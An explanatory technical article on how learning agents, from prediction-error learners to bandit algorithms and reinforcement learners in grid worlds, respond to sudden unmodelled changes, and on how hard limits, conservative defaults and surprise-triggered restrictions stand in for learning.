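# How learning agents cope with sudden shocks that no model anticipated, and what safety constraints do in place of learning

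## What an unmodelled shock is and why prediction error can fail

A learning agent is a program, machine, animal or person that acts, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour. Most learning agents correct themselves using *prediction error*, the difference between what they predicted and what they observed. This takes little computation and works on many tasks, but the errors must arrive in time and carry usable information. An *unmodelled shock* is a sudden change that had zero or negligible probability under every model the agent could consider. Such a shock often produces no timely, usable errors, so designers and regulators place constraints on many learning agents that apply whether or not the agent has learned anything.

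### Learning from prediction error

The basic update fits on one line:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × error

A commuter expects the trip to work to take 30 minutes, but one morning it takes 40, an error of 10 minutes. The commuter can correct the estimate by a fraction of that error, called the step size or, in psychology, the learning rate. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 31 minutes. With a step size of 1, it is 40, and only the latest morning counts. In *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a review of research on human learning, Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025) explain that this rule needs little memory or computation because the learner stores one prediction, computes one error and makes one adjustment.

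If the commuter uses a step size of 1/n on the nth trip, the estimate equals the plain average of all trips so far, which is ideal as long as nothing changes. But if the trip lengthens for good from about 30 minutes to 60 after 1,000 trips, the average needs another 1,000 trips to close half the gap. A constant step size of 0.1 closes half of it in seven trips, but the estimate never settles, because every slow morning moves it by a tenth of the error.

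More elaborate learners choose among hypotheses about how the world produces what they observe, and the set of hypotheses a learner can choose from is its *model class*. Even the simple averaging rule has an implicit model class, in which each hypothesis describes the trip with a single number. A model class can be very large and still leave out the truth. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), a paper in economic theory, uses the standard term "misspecified" for a model if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data.

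### Four kinds of change

Travel times vary from day to day with the traffic. *Specifying the timescale of early life unpredictability*, a paper on child development, uses this example to distinguish noise, which scatters outcomes around a constant mean, from a real change in the mean, such as when road works close the usual road. An agent facing noise should average over a long period and learn very little from any one morning. The mean can also drift slowly, perhaps by a few seconds a week as a suburb grows, and an agent with a small constant step size can track this drift with a short lag.

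When a model allows for a sudden jump, the learner has reserved some probability for it. Modellers usually do this with a hazard rate, the chance per step that the old situation ends and a new one begins. The learner can then weigh two explanations for a large error, bad luck or a jump. If a jump looks likely, the learning rate rises towards 1 and the learner starts almost afresh. An unmodelled shock is just as sudden, but none of the learner's hypotheses gives it any probability. For example, the bridge on the commuter's route collapses, and the commuter had never considered that a bridge could.

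The same event can be an ordinary jump for one learner and an unmodelled shock for another. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, tested something close to this with a board game. Players chose about 500 times among six locations that paid small gains or losses in Swiss francs. The odds occasionally jumped without notice, four times as often at the red locations as at the blue ones. When the researchers told 30 players that jumps would occur, a Bayesian model that allowed for jumps fitted their choices better than simple prediction-error learning did. That advantage disappeared among 43 players who were told nothing about how the game produced its outcomes, and among 32 who were told everything except the jumps, even though those 32 knew the description was incomplete. Few of the uninformed players reported any instability afterwards,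 and one explained staying at a favourite location after a run of bad outcomes as an attempt to be rational. The groups overlapped because the researchers invited players from the uninformed treatment to the others, so the order of play may account for part of the difference.

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes, from calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others, where nobody can work one out. He also described occurrences so "revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. These come closest to an unmodelled shock.

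### Bayes' rule outside the model class

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it after every observation:

posterior of a hypothesis = (prior × probability it gave the event) ÷ (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

If every hypothesis gave the event probability zero, the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule are both zero. The posterior is therefore undefined, and the learner has no new beliefs.

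Theorists mostly exclude this case by assumption. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) allows all of an agent's hypotheses to be wrong, but assumes that the agent never observes something to which they all assign zero probability. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* contains a similar condition. Much other work relies on the stronger assumption that the prior gives the true environment at least some probability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss this assumption, called realizability, in *Embedded Agency*.

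The usual precaution, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule, is to give every logically possible event a nonzero probability. The division then works, but the answer can be badly misleading. Suppose the commuter considers two hypotheses equally likely, heavy traffic and ordinary traffic, and the collapsed bridge causes a four-hour delay. The probability of such a delay was 10⁻⁶ under heavy traffic and 10⁻⁹ under ordinary traffic. The ratio is 1,000, so even odds become 1,000 to 1 for heavy traffic, a posterior of 99.9%. Both hypotheses are wrong, but the commuter is now almost certain of one and will sit in the car waiting for the queue to clear.

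More data may not help if the model is false. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain that the posterior then concentrates, exponentially fast, on the hypotheses that diverge least from the data. If one wrong hypothesis gives each observation a natural log probability 0.1 higher, on average, than another does, 100 observations typically favour it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The favoured hypothesis may still be far from the truth in the respect that matters. If two hypotheses fit equally well, the posterior can swing between them forever.

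Gelman and Shalizi also reject the obvious fix of adding a hypothesis called "none of the above". It would require stating how probable the data are under a hypothesis with no content, and even then it would change the posterior substantially. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) proposes a more modest remedy, raising the probability of foreseen events to cover unforeseen ones with similar consequences. For example, a commuter could plan for the road being shut for months, whatever the reason. This seems sensible, but it helps only to the extent that the shock resembles an event already foreseen.

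Even without realizability, when the true environment is not in its prior, a learner that mixes many hypotheses in the right way never falls more than a fixed amount behind the best of them in predictive accuracy. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this guarantee covers only predictions. The known results on the quality of actions chosen by AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior spans computable environments, still require the true environment to be in the prior.

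### Measuring surprise

Many systems that respond to unexpected events first measure how unexpected each one is. The usual measure of this *surprise*, according to *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019), is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the observation. In base 2, the unit is the bit, so an event of probability one half scores 1 bit, one of probability 10⁻⁶ about 20 bits, one of probability 10⁻⁹ about 30 bits, and one of probability zero infinity. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width, surprise is the squared prediction error multiplied by a constant, plus another constant.

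A high score does not always mean that something has changed. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so it scores 20 bits, the same as the four-hour delay under the heavy-traffic hypothesis. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Mutual Information Surprise* with darts that land evenly over a board, where every exact position is improbable but the thrower learns nothing from any of them. One alternative measures how far an observation shifts the learner's beliefs, but Wang and colleagues note that this measure shrinks as data accumulate, because a single observation hardly changes a well-trained learner's beliefs. Another, the Bayes Factor surprise, divides the probability an untrained learner would have given the event by the probability the trained learner gave it. The coin sequence then scores 1, as it should,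 if both learners take the coin to be fair. But both probabilities still come from the same model class, so an event that every hypothesis rules out again produces zero divided by zero.

### How prediction error fails

*No warning* means that the prediction error stays small until the shock. For example, a laptop's disk returns every file correctly for four years and then suddenly fails. Every day until then, the owner correctly predicted that it would work, and each success made the owner a little more confident.

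Such a record can put an upper bound on how often an event occurs. Suppose an event has the same probability p at every step, the steps are independent, and 1,000 steps pass without it. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.299%, so with 95% confidence the event's rate is at most about 0.3% per step. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the upper bound at roughly 3/n after n uneventful trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero, provided n is above 30. The exact bound, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At n = 30, the exact bound is 9.5%, while the rule of three gives 10%.

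The bound still allows a true rate of 0.3%, at which the next 1,000 steps would have a 95% chance of containing at least one event. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million uneventful steps. These bounds hold only if the next step comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A shock is a change in that distribution, so the 1,000 quiet steps put no bound on what happens after it. They also put no bound on when the shock will come if its probability varies over time.

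With a *fatal first error*, the first large error comes with irreversible damage. Someone who eats a death cap mushroom to find out whether it is edible may die before they can use what they learned, even if their update rule works well. Some researchers have therefore designed agents that ask a mentor before taking an unfamiliar step.

An *unobserved change* leaves no error to learn from, because the agent's behaviour or sensors never reveal it. Suppose road works close a commuter's usual road and the commuter switches to another. If the commuter never tries the old road again after it reopens, the estimate for it stays wrong for years. Sensors can cause the same problem. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is as silent in a fire as a working one is in clean air.

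An *uninformative error* shows that something is wrong, but no hypothesis in the model class explains it. For example, a baker who knows only about oven temperature and baking time finds that the bread has stopped rising because the yeast is dead. The error is large and appears with every loaf. The baker will still adjust the temperature and time, and may settle on whichever setting produces the least bad loaf.

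Statisticians often meet this failure and can partly address it by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. If the two differ too much, they reject the model, even if they have no alternative. Gelman and Shalizi describe doing this in a study of American voters. Their first model let the overall Republican share vary from state to state but held the effect of income constant. Graphs showed that it did not fit, so they built a larger model in which the effect of income varied too. That model also failed after the 2008 election, when they wanted to include ethnic groups, and they expanded it again. The checks showed that the models did not fit, but people had to come up with the new hypotheses, and they had months to do it. An agent that can only learn by reweighting the hypotheses it already has cannot add new ones.

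### Constraints that stand in for learning

A *hard limit* is a bound on actions or states that is enforced regardless of what the learner estimates. For example, a speed governor may keep a lorry from exceeding 90 kilometres an hour. Because a hard limit is in force before any error occurs, it can help against shocks that come without warning and against fatal first errors. But the designer must know beforehand which bound is safe, and a shock can change that. A speed of 90 kilometres an hour may be reasonable on a dry motorway but is far too fast on sudden ice. The limit also slows the lorry on ordinary days, when it could safely go faster.

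A *conservative default* is an action fixed in advance for cases of doubt, such as stopping, holding still or asking a human. Many trains brake automatically if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. Nobody has to work out why the driver let go, so a default is attractive when errors don't show what went wrong. But the designer must know which action is safe. Braking is a good choice on open track but a poor one in a burning tunnel, so a default that suits almost every case of doubt may be wrong in the one nobody modelled. The default also applies only when doubt is detected, and a learner that is 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis has almost none to detect.

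A *surprise-triggered restriction* is a limit that switches on or tightens when a measure of surprise, or the severity of an incident, passes a threshold. For example, a bank can block a card after several purchases in an unfamiliar country without knowing whether a thief or a tourist is using it. The main advantage over a permanent limit is that the restriction interferes little on ordinary days. But the bank must know beforehand which signal to watch, and choose a threshold. A lower threshold shortens the detection delay between the theft and the block but produces more *false alarms*, restrictions triggered although nothing relevant has changed. Because the restriction takes effect only after a signal, it usually comes too late to prevent a fatal first error. An unobserved change never triggers it, so a thief who buys only what the owner usually buys can keep using the card.

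## A bandit learner whose best option suddenly fails

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and sees only the result of the option it chose. Statisticians first used the problem to model clinical trials, and engineers now apply it to recommending news and choosing radio channels. Choices have no effect on later rounds, which makes the problem a favourable setting for measuring how fast learning alone can recover from a shock.

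Suppose option A has succeeded in 80% of 1,000 tries and its success rate then drops to 20%, while option B succeeds 50% of the time. The learner already knows B's rate and always picks the option with the higher estimated success rate. Until it switches, each try of A yields 0.3 fewer successes on average than a try of B would. The first 1,000 results give no warning of the drop, but the learner gets useful errors immediately afterwards because it keeps choosing A, which now fails four times out of five.

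As with the commuter's travel times, a plain average needs another 1,000 tries to close half the gap, which here brings the expected estimate for A down to B's 50%. By then the learner has lost about 300 successes. With a constant step size of 0.1, the same drop takes about 7 tries, and the learner loses about 2 successes. But at that step size, five failures in a row take the estimate from 80% to 47%. An option that still works 80% of the time produces such a run about once every 3,900 tries. Other unlucky sequences can also push the estimate below 50%, so the learner will sometimes abandon an option that hasn't failed.

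### Windows and discounting

A sliding window averages only the most recent results. With a window of 100 tries of A, each new result after the drop replaces one from before it, and the expected estimate reaches 50% after 50 tries. A window of 20 needs only 10 tries. But while A is healthy, a window of 20 contains at least 10 failures about 0.26% of the time, whereas the chance that a window of 100 contains at least 50 is below one in a billion.

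Discounting keeps every result but multiplies its weight by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, a result from 10 tries ago counts about 35% as much as the newest one. Over a long history this is equivalent to a constant step size of 0.1, so the estimate again takes about 7 tries to fall to 50%. A factor of 0.99 gives a steadier estimate, but the same fall takes 69 tries.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses both methods as additions to UCB ("upper confidence bound"). UCB adds to each option's average reward a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that option more, then picks the option with the highest total. The sliding-window version counts only the last τ plays across all options, so an option that the learner has neglected for a while regains a large bonus and gets another try.

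The designer must fix the window length beforehand. For successes scored as 0 or 1, Garivier and Moulines recommend τ = 2√(T log T ÷ Υ), where T is the total number of plays and Υ is the number of changes. With 10,000 plays and two changes, the window is about 430 plays. A designer who doesn't know how many shocks will come can't calculate this length.

### Detecting a drop with CUSUM

Another approach is to keep all the data until a detector finds a change and then start again. The classical detector is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which keeps a counter that starts at zero. After each try, it divides the probability the result would have after the change by the probability it would have before, and adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to the counter. If the counter falls below zero, the detector resets it to zero, and if it reaches a threshold, it raises an alarm.

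In the example, a failure has probability 0.8 after the drop and 0.2 before it, so each failure adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the counter, and each success subtracts the same amount. In units of 1.39, the counter goes up one for a failure and down one for a success. Successes keep bringing it back to zero before the drop, but it climbs afterward because most of A's results are then failures.

The average climb per try is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. For an option whose success rate changes from p to q, it is:

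KL = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, this gives 0.83. The standard approximation for the detection delay is then:

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ KL

If the designer accepts one false alarm every 10,000 tries, the delay is approximately ln(10,000) ÷ 0.83, or about 11 tries, and the learner loses about 3 successes in that time. Exact calculation, which is possible for a counter this simple, gives slightly shorter average delays.

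| Threshold (in steps of 1.39) | Average tries between false alarms | Average tries from drop to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 36,395 | 11.1 |

Each extra step in the threshold makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds fewer than two tries to the delay, so a high threshold is usually better. Suppose that after each alarm the learner tries B 20 times before it trusts A again, which loses 6 successes if the alarm was false. False alarms then lose about 44 successes per 1,000 tries at a threshold of 3, and less than one at a threshold of 6. The lower threshold saves only 1.5 successes per real drop, so it would be better only if drops came at least once every 34 tries or so.

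### When nobody knows what the change will be

CUSUM needs the success rate after the change, which can't be known in advance if the shock is unmodelled. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) rejects CUSUM for bandits because the rates before and after the change are both unknown. In the example, the detector with a threshold of 6 is tuned for a drop to 20%, which it detects after 9 tries on average. If A drops to 40% instead, detection takes 21 tries on average. If A improves to 95%, the counter stays close to zero and the detector almost never reacts.

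Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, combined UCB with a modified CUSUM test. The test estimates the old rate from an option's first tries, then looks for a shift in either direction. The designer still has to choose the smallest shift worth detecting.

A *generalised likelihood-ratio test* removes that choice by using the data to estimate the success rates before and after a change. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) used one in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*. After n tries of an option, the test splits the results at every possible point and calculates, for each split, how much better two separate success rates explain the data than a single rate does. If the best split scores above a threshold, the test declares a change.

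The test takes longer to detect a change because it has to allow for every possible split and every possible pair of rates, so its threshold must be higher and must rise slowly with n. Besson and colleagues recommend ln(n^1.5 ÷ δ) in practice, where δ is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With δ at 1 in 10,000 and results that match the expected rates exactly, the test needs 25 tries to detect A's drop, compared with about 11 for CUSUM. Part of the difference comes from the stricter limit on false alarms. The larger threshold for which Besson and colleagues prove their guarantee would need about 70 tries. The test also takes more computation because it revisits every earlier try at each step, although they found that checking only some of the splits barely reduced performance.

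Such a test treats many unmodelled shocks as jumps of unknown size in the success rate, but someone must still have foreseen that success rates could jump. The test also assumes that results are independent and that the average stays constant between jumps. If A kept its 80% success rate but its failures began to come in long runs, none of the test's hypotheses would describe the change.

### An abandoned option that improves

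Suppose the learner has switched to B, and A then recovers to an 80% success rate. The learner's estimate that B succeeds half the time is still correct, so its prediction errors look normal. But it loses an average of 0.3 successes per play for as long as it plays B instead of A. No detector can find this unobserved change without new data from A.

*Forced exploration* supplies these data by making the learner try every option at regular intervals, with no exceptions. If the learner tries A on every 50th play, CUSUM with a threshold of 6 needs about 470 plays to detect A's recovery, and the learner loses about 140 successes in that time. Trying A on every 10th play reduces the loss to about 25. But until A recovers, the learner loses 6 successes per 1,000 plays by trying it on every 50th play and 30 by trying it on every 10th. The right frequency therefore depends on how often options recover,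 which the learner doesn't know.

GLR-klUCB, an algorithm by Besson and colleagues, does not require the number of changes to be known in advance. It starts with infrequent forced tries and, after each change it detects, makes them more frequent in proportion to the square root of the number of restarts. This seems a reasonable substitute, but the first recovery can go unnoticed for a long time.

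### How much a learner must lose

Researchers compare these methods by their regret, which here means the reward lost relative to always choosing the option that is best at the time. When nothing changes, UCB's regret over T rounds grows only with the logarithm of T, because it rarely tries inferior options. Garivier and Moulines proved that if a policy has regret R on an unchanging problem, there is a version of the problem with two changes on which its regret is at least a constant times T ÷ R, so a lower R raises this minimum.

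The proof divides the T plays into blocks and makes a neglected option the best one during a single block. A policy that rarely tries this option must hardly try it at all in some blocks, and its data from those blocks look almost the same whether or not the option has improved. Over 10,000 plays, ignoring constants, a policy that loses about 9 when nothing changes can lose about 1,100 when the neglected option improves. The best compromise is to lose about √T, or 100, in both cases, so no policy can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √T.

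In a simulation with three options over 10,000 plays, Garivier and Moulines raised the third option's chance of reward from 40% to 90% at play 3,000 and returned it to 40% at play 5,000. The first option's chance stayed at 50%. Standard UCB responded quickly to the rise because it had tried the third option so seldom that its bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first option. The windowed and discounted versions wasted much less time, though Garivier and Moulines had tuned them using the length of the run and the number of changes.

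With such tuning, their proven regret bounds grow as √(ΥT log T) for the sliding window and √(ΥT) × log T for discounting. Both bounds hold for a fixed gap between the options. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, let the gap shrink as T grows and obtained a worse result for sliding-window UCB. With at most one change and any window length, its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), until it reaches a fixed share of T. At that rate, a run 100 times longer multiplies the regret by about 22, compared with about 10 at a √T rate. A short window makes the learner keep rechecking options that are nearly as good as the best, while a long one retains outdated results. Another algorithm, EXP3.S, achieves roughly √T on the same problems, so the higher regret comes from using a window.

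GLR-klUCB has a guarantee of order √(ΥAT ln T) ÷ Δ², where A is the number of options and Δ is the size of the smallest change, and it does not need the number of changes as an input. The guarantee holds only if the changes are far enough apart for the detector to find each one. In the example, with two options, 10,000 plays and changes of 0.6, that spacing is on the order of 1,200 plays.

Attempts to remove such conditions have had setbacks. In 2021, Wei and Luo published MASTER, a method they claimed would achieve near-optimal regret on a wide range of problems without any knowledge of the changes. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) calculates that MASTER's regret bound is no better than the trivial bound, which assumes the maximum loss on every play, unless the run is longer than about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. *DARLING* (2026) identifies an error in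 MASTER's published proof that may have no easy fix.

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, returned to the simpler combination of an ordinary bandit algorithm, a change detector and forced exploration. Their guarantee also doesn't require knowing the number of changes, but the changes must again be detectable and well separated. In simulations of 50,000 plays, they dropped the separation requirement and let the expected number of changes range from about 9 to 660. Their method had lower regret than its competitors, but its lead narrowed when changes were frequent because it missed more of them. When the environment drifted quickly, a discounting method given the true amount of variation beat it in two of three tests. Restarting seems to suit rare, large shocks better than constant movement.

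### Shift-aware Q-learning on a frozen lake

In most learning problems, actions also affect what happens next. *Q-learning* handles this by estimating the future reward of each action in each situation and correcting the estimate by a fraction of each prediction error. A version called QUCB adds a UCB bonus that shrinks as the number of visits grows. After a sudden change, the visit counts are still high, so the bonus stays small and the learner continues with its old policy.

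In *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026) present DQUCB, which divides its exploration bonus by an estimate of how likely the latest transition was. The estimate is fitted to the 100 most recent transitions. An improbable transition increases the bonus, so the agent explores more after a surprise, whereas a surprise-triggered restriction would limit what it can do.

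They tested it on Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid that the learner must cross without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and a fall ends the episode with no reward. With probability ε, the learner slips sideways instead of moving in the direction it chose. ε was 0 for the first 20,000 episodes, 1/2 for the next 20,000, and 2/3 after that. The next table gives the regret each method added in each phase, calculated from the cumulative averages over 10 runs. UCBVI is a more computationally intensive method that estimates all the transition probabilities.

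| Method | Episodes 1–20,000 (no slipping) | Episodes 20,001–40,000 (ε = 1/2) | Episodes 40,001–60,000 (ε = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUCB | 4,512 | 3,059 | 1,380 |
| UCBVI | 4,514 | 1,224 | 966 |
| DQUCB | 4,514 | 613 | 828 |

DQUCB lost about a fifth as much as QUCB after the first shift. Its advantage over UCBVI is less certain, because UCBVI had the lower regret according to the paper's main text. The result also depends on the settings of the likelihood estimate. When Bui and colleagues fitted the estimate to only the latest transition, DQUCB's total regret was 8,943, almost the same as QUCB's 8,951.

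A separate experiment varied the severity of a single shift after 25,000 of 50,000 episodes, with ε rising from zero to 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4. DQUCB had lower regret than QUCB at every level, but all methods did worse as ε increased. At 3/4, where the learner moved in its chosen direction only a quarter of the time, all of them, including UCBVI, struggled to settle on a good policy. Regret compares each method with the best policy for the new ice, so a lower achievable reward alone doesn't explain the result. Successful crossings probably became so rare that the learners had little to learn from.

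### Losses a learner can recover from

All these guarantees assume that no single mistake does much harm. Garivier and Moulines require rewards to lie between zero and a known maximum, and Besson and colleagues require them to lie between zero and one. A bad choice therefore loses at most the maximum reward, and the next round offers the same options again. Mistakes in Frozen Lake also have limited consequences, because a learner that falls into a hole starts the next episode back on the shore.

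Without this assumption, even a short delay can be too long. Suppose that after A's drop, each failure has a 10% chance of destroying the learner. A fails 80% of the time, so each try has an 8% chance of destroying the learner, which leaves it a 40% chance of surviving the 11 tries that CUSUM needs. Forced exploration adds to the danger because it repeatedly sends the learner back to options it has reason to avoid, so some designers let the learner ask a mentor first.

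## Reinforcement learners in grid worlds that change without notice

On the frozen lake, the ice grew more slippery, but the goal and the holes stayed where they were. Other changes reverse a fact the learner has relied on thousands of times, such as which key opens a door. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a test bed for such changes. It builds on MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzles in which an agent moves from square to square, picks up keys, opens doors and tries to reach a goal.

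An experimenter trains the agent until its performance stops improving, then changes one rule of the world. The agent can take the same actions, receives the same kind of observations and still earns its reward by reaching the goal. Nobody tells it about the change, so it can only find out through its own experience.

A change can affect objects, such as a door that is now locked, or the agent's own actions, such as a forward step that now covers two squares. It can alter a single property, such as whether a door is locked, or a relation, such as which key fits which door. Balloch and colleagues also classify changes by their effect on the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, a *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* keeps it the same length but requires different actions. NovGrid includes 11 ready-made changes that cover these categories.

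The baseline agent trained for 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, on a 6 × 6 grid with one door and two keys. After that, the other key opened the door. The agent used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which adjusts a neural network's choice of actions directly from the rewards of its latest attempts. PPO has no model of the world, so it can learn what a change implies only from the rewards it receives afterwards.

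The old policy earned about 0.05 in the changed world, where an agent acting at random earned nothing. After one more episode of learning, the reward was 0.22. The reward leveled off at around 0.8 after about 300,000 further steps, lower than before the switch. Balloch and colleagues expected a weak recovery because this agent could respond to the change only by continuing to learn as before.

### Three learners and three changes

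Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, compared PPO with two learners that have a model of the world. DreamerV2 trains a neural network to predict how the world responds to actions, then trains its policy entirely on sequences that this network generates. WorldCloner, their own system, combines a PPO policy with explicit rules about what each action does under which conditions. When events contradict the rules, it revises them and trains the policy on a mixture of 60% real and 40% simulated experience.

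They tested all three learners on 8 × 8 grids with three changes:

- **DoorKeyChange** is a delta. At first only the yellow key opens the door to the goal, and afterwards only the blue key does.
- **LavaProof** is a shortcut. A pool of lava lies along the side of a maze nearest the goal, and at first it destroys any agent that enters. Then the lava becomes harmless, and the agent can walk straight across it.
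- **LavaHurts** is a barrier and the reverse of LavaProof. The agent learns to cross harmless lava, which then becomes deadly.

The rule changed at episode 50,000, well after all the learners had settled on a policy. Balloch and colleagues measured recovery as the number of steps in the changed world until a moving average of performance reached 95% of its final level. The table gives averages over three runs.

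| Change | Learner | Reward before | Final reward | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKeyChange | PPO | 0.973 | 0.971 | 2,250,000 |
| | DreamerV2 | 0.971 | 0.973 | 530,000 |
| | WorldCloner | 0.972 | 0.970 | 980,000 |
| LavaProof | PPO | 0.972 | 0.991 | 139,000 |
| | DreamerV2 | 0.965 | never adapted | never adapted |
| | WorldCloner | 0.972 | 0.991 | 83,000 |
| LavaHurts | PPO | 0.992 | 0.971 | 2,080,000 |
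| | DreamerV2 | 0.992 | 0.968 | 1,050,000 |
| | WorldCloner | 0.992 | 0.972 | 1,070,000 |

In DoorKeyChange, the old policy fails at once: the agent carries the yellow key to the door and cannot unlock it. WorldCloner, which stops learning once its policy has settled, detects a change when the same rule fails twice in a row. It then deletes the rule that the yellow key opens the door. The door no longer opens in its simulated practice either, so standing in front of it with the yellow key loses its value and the policy starts to choose other actions. Eventually the agent arrives with the blue key, the door opens, and WorldCloner adds a new rule.

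From the first error, the agent could tell that the yellow key had stopped working, but not that the blue one had started to, so it had to discover that by trial. WorldCloner can write a rule for any transition it observes, which gives it an advantage over a learner that can only reweight a fixed list of hypotheses. But the rules can only use features that the designers supplied, such as the colour and position of objects and what the agent is carrying. If the door opened only on every third attempt, no rule about those features would explain it. The threshold of two failures also suits a world where actions always have the same effect, and would raise many false alarms in a noisy one.

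DreamerV2 needed only about half as many steps here as WorldCloner, despite WorldCloner's explicit rules, but it made 382 million policy updates compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million. This is a good trade when computation is plentiful and real steps are limited, as they are for a physical robot. Individual runs varied a lot around the averages. In some runs of DoorKeyChange and LavaHurts, both model-based learners found the new solution very early but didn't settle on it consistently. They nearly tied on LavaHurts, and with only three runs each, it is hard to tell which is better.

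In LavaHurts, the old policy also fails immediately, with far more severe consequences. The agent walks into the lava as usual and is destroyed. A single robot would not survive this first error, but here, as on the frozen lake, all three learners could restart without limit. They needed a million or more steps to recover.

### A shortcut that the agent never finds

In LavaProof, lava becomes harmless, but the trained agent doesn't observe the change. It still avoids the lava and reaches the goal by the longer route. Its predictions along that route remain correct, so it has no error to learn from.

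DreamerV2 never discovered the shortcut, even after 2.5 million steps in several runs. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the policy, which trained only on the model's predictions, avoided it. The world model therefore received no data to correct the prediction. The other two learners escaped this loop because slight variations in their policies between attempts eventually took them into the lava, but both needed more than 25,000 steps before they reacted at all.

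MiniGrid's default reward is 1 minus a small deduction proportional to the number of steps taken. A rise from 0.972 to 0.991 therefore means the new route is about a third as long as the old one. But the reward improves by just 0.019 per episode, so a learner that misses the shortcut still scores almost as well as one that finds it.

Forced exploration, as in the bandit problem, would eventually reveal the shortcut, but each test while the lava was still deadly would score −1 instead of 0.972. One such failure loses about as much reward as 100 episodes of using the shortcut would gain. Regular tests are worthwhile only if the lava is fairly likely to become safe, and here too the agent doesn't know how likely that is. The learned avoidance works much like an imposed hard limit. It protects the agent while the lava is dangerous but also keeps it from finding out when the lava has become safe.

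In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) studied how the choice of exploration method affects recovery. He ran eleven methods on DoorKeyChange, with the environment changing after 5 million steps. NoisyNets, which adds adjustable random noise to the neural network's weights, recovered quickly and collected high reward while recovering. On a simulated walking robot whose thigh suddenly became longer, NoisyNets and DIAYN, a method that practises many distinguishable behaviours, adapted fastest and performed best. When lava became safe, only some of the methods ever found the shortcut.

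The speed figures count only runs that learned both the original and the changed task, so a method that often fails to recover can look fast if its few successful runs were quick. Balloch also tested a different representation of the world, in which the model first predicts named facts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. He found that this helped agents keep what they knew and adapt. It probably helps most when the named facts include whatever has changed.

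### Changes in the world, the view and the reward

All these changes affected how the world responds to actions. An agent's sensors or rewards can also change, and a learner that copes with one kind of change may not cope with another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its policy turns into an action, how the environment moves to its next state, and what reward follows. A change in each part is a different kind of shift.

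They tested three learners on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and introduced one change after episode 250 of 400. PPO was one of them. A2C also adjusts its policy directly from its latest attempts, while DQN is Q-learning with a neural network that learns from stored past experience. Three of the changes were:

- **Transitions:** the obstacles, which had stood still, moved by one square at every step.
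- **Observations:** the agent's view of its surroundings shifted by one square in both directions, so that everything appeared slightly out of place.
- **Rewards:** the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1, the reward for reaching the target fell from 10 to 1, and the cost of each move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1.

The next table gives success rates averaged over five runs. For each change, the first figure is the lowest rate after the change and the second is the rate at episode 400.

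| Learner | Before the change | Transitions | Observations | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 96% | 66%, then 91% | 17%, then 61% | 46%, then 68% |
| A2C | 81% | 41%, then 44% | 33%, then 65% | 53%, then 61% |
| PPO | 73% | 29%, then 40% | 54%, then 90% | 50%, then 62% |

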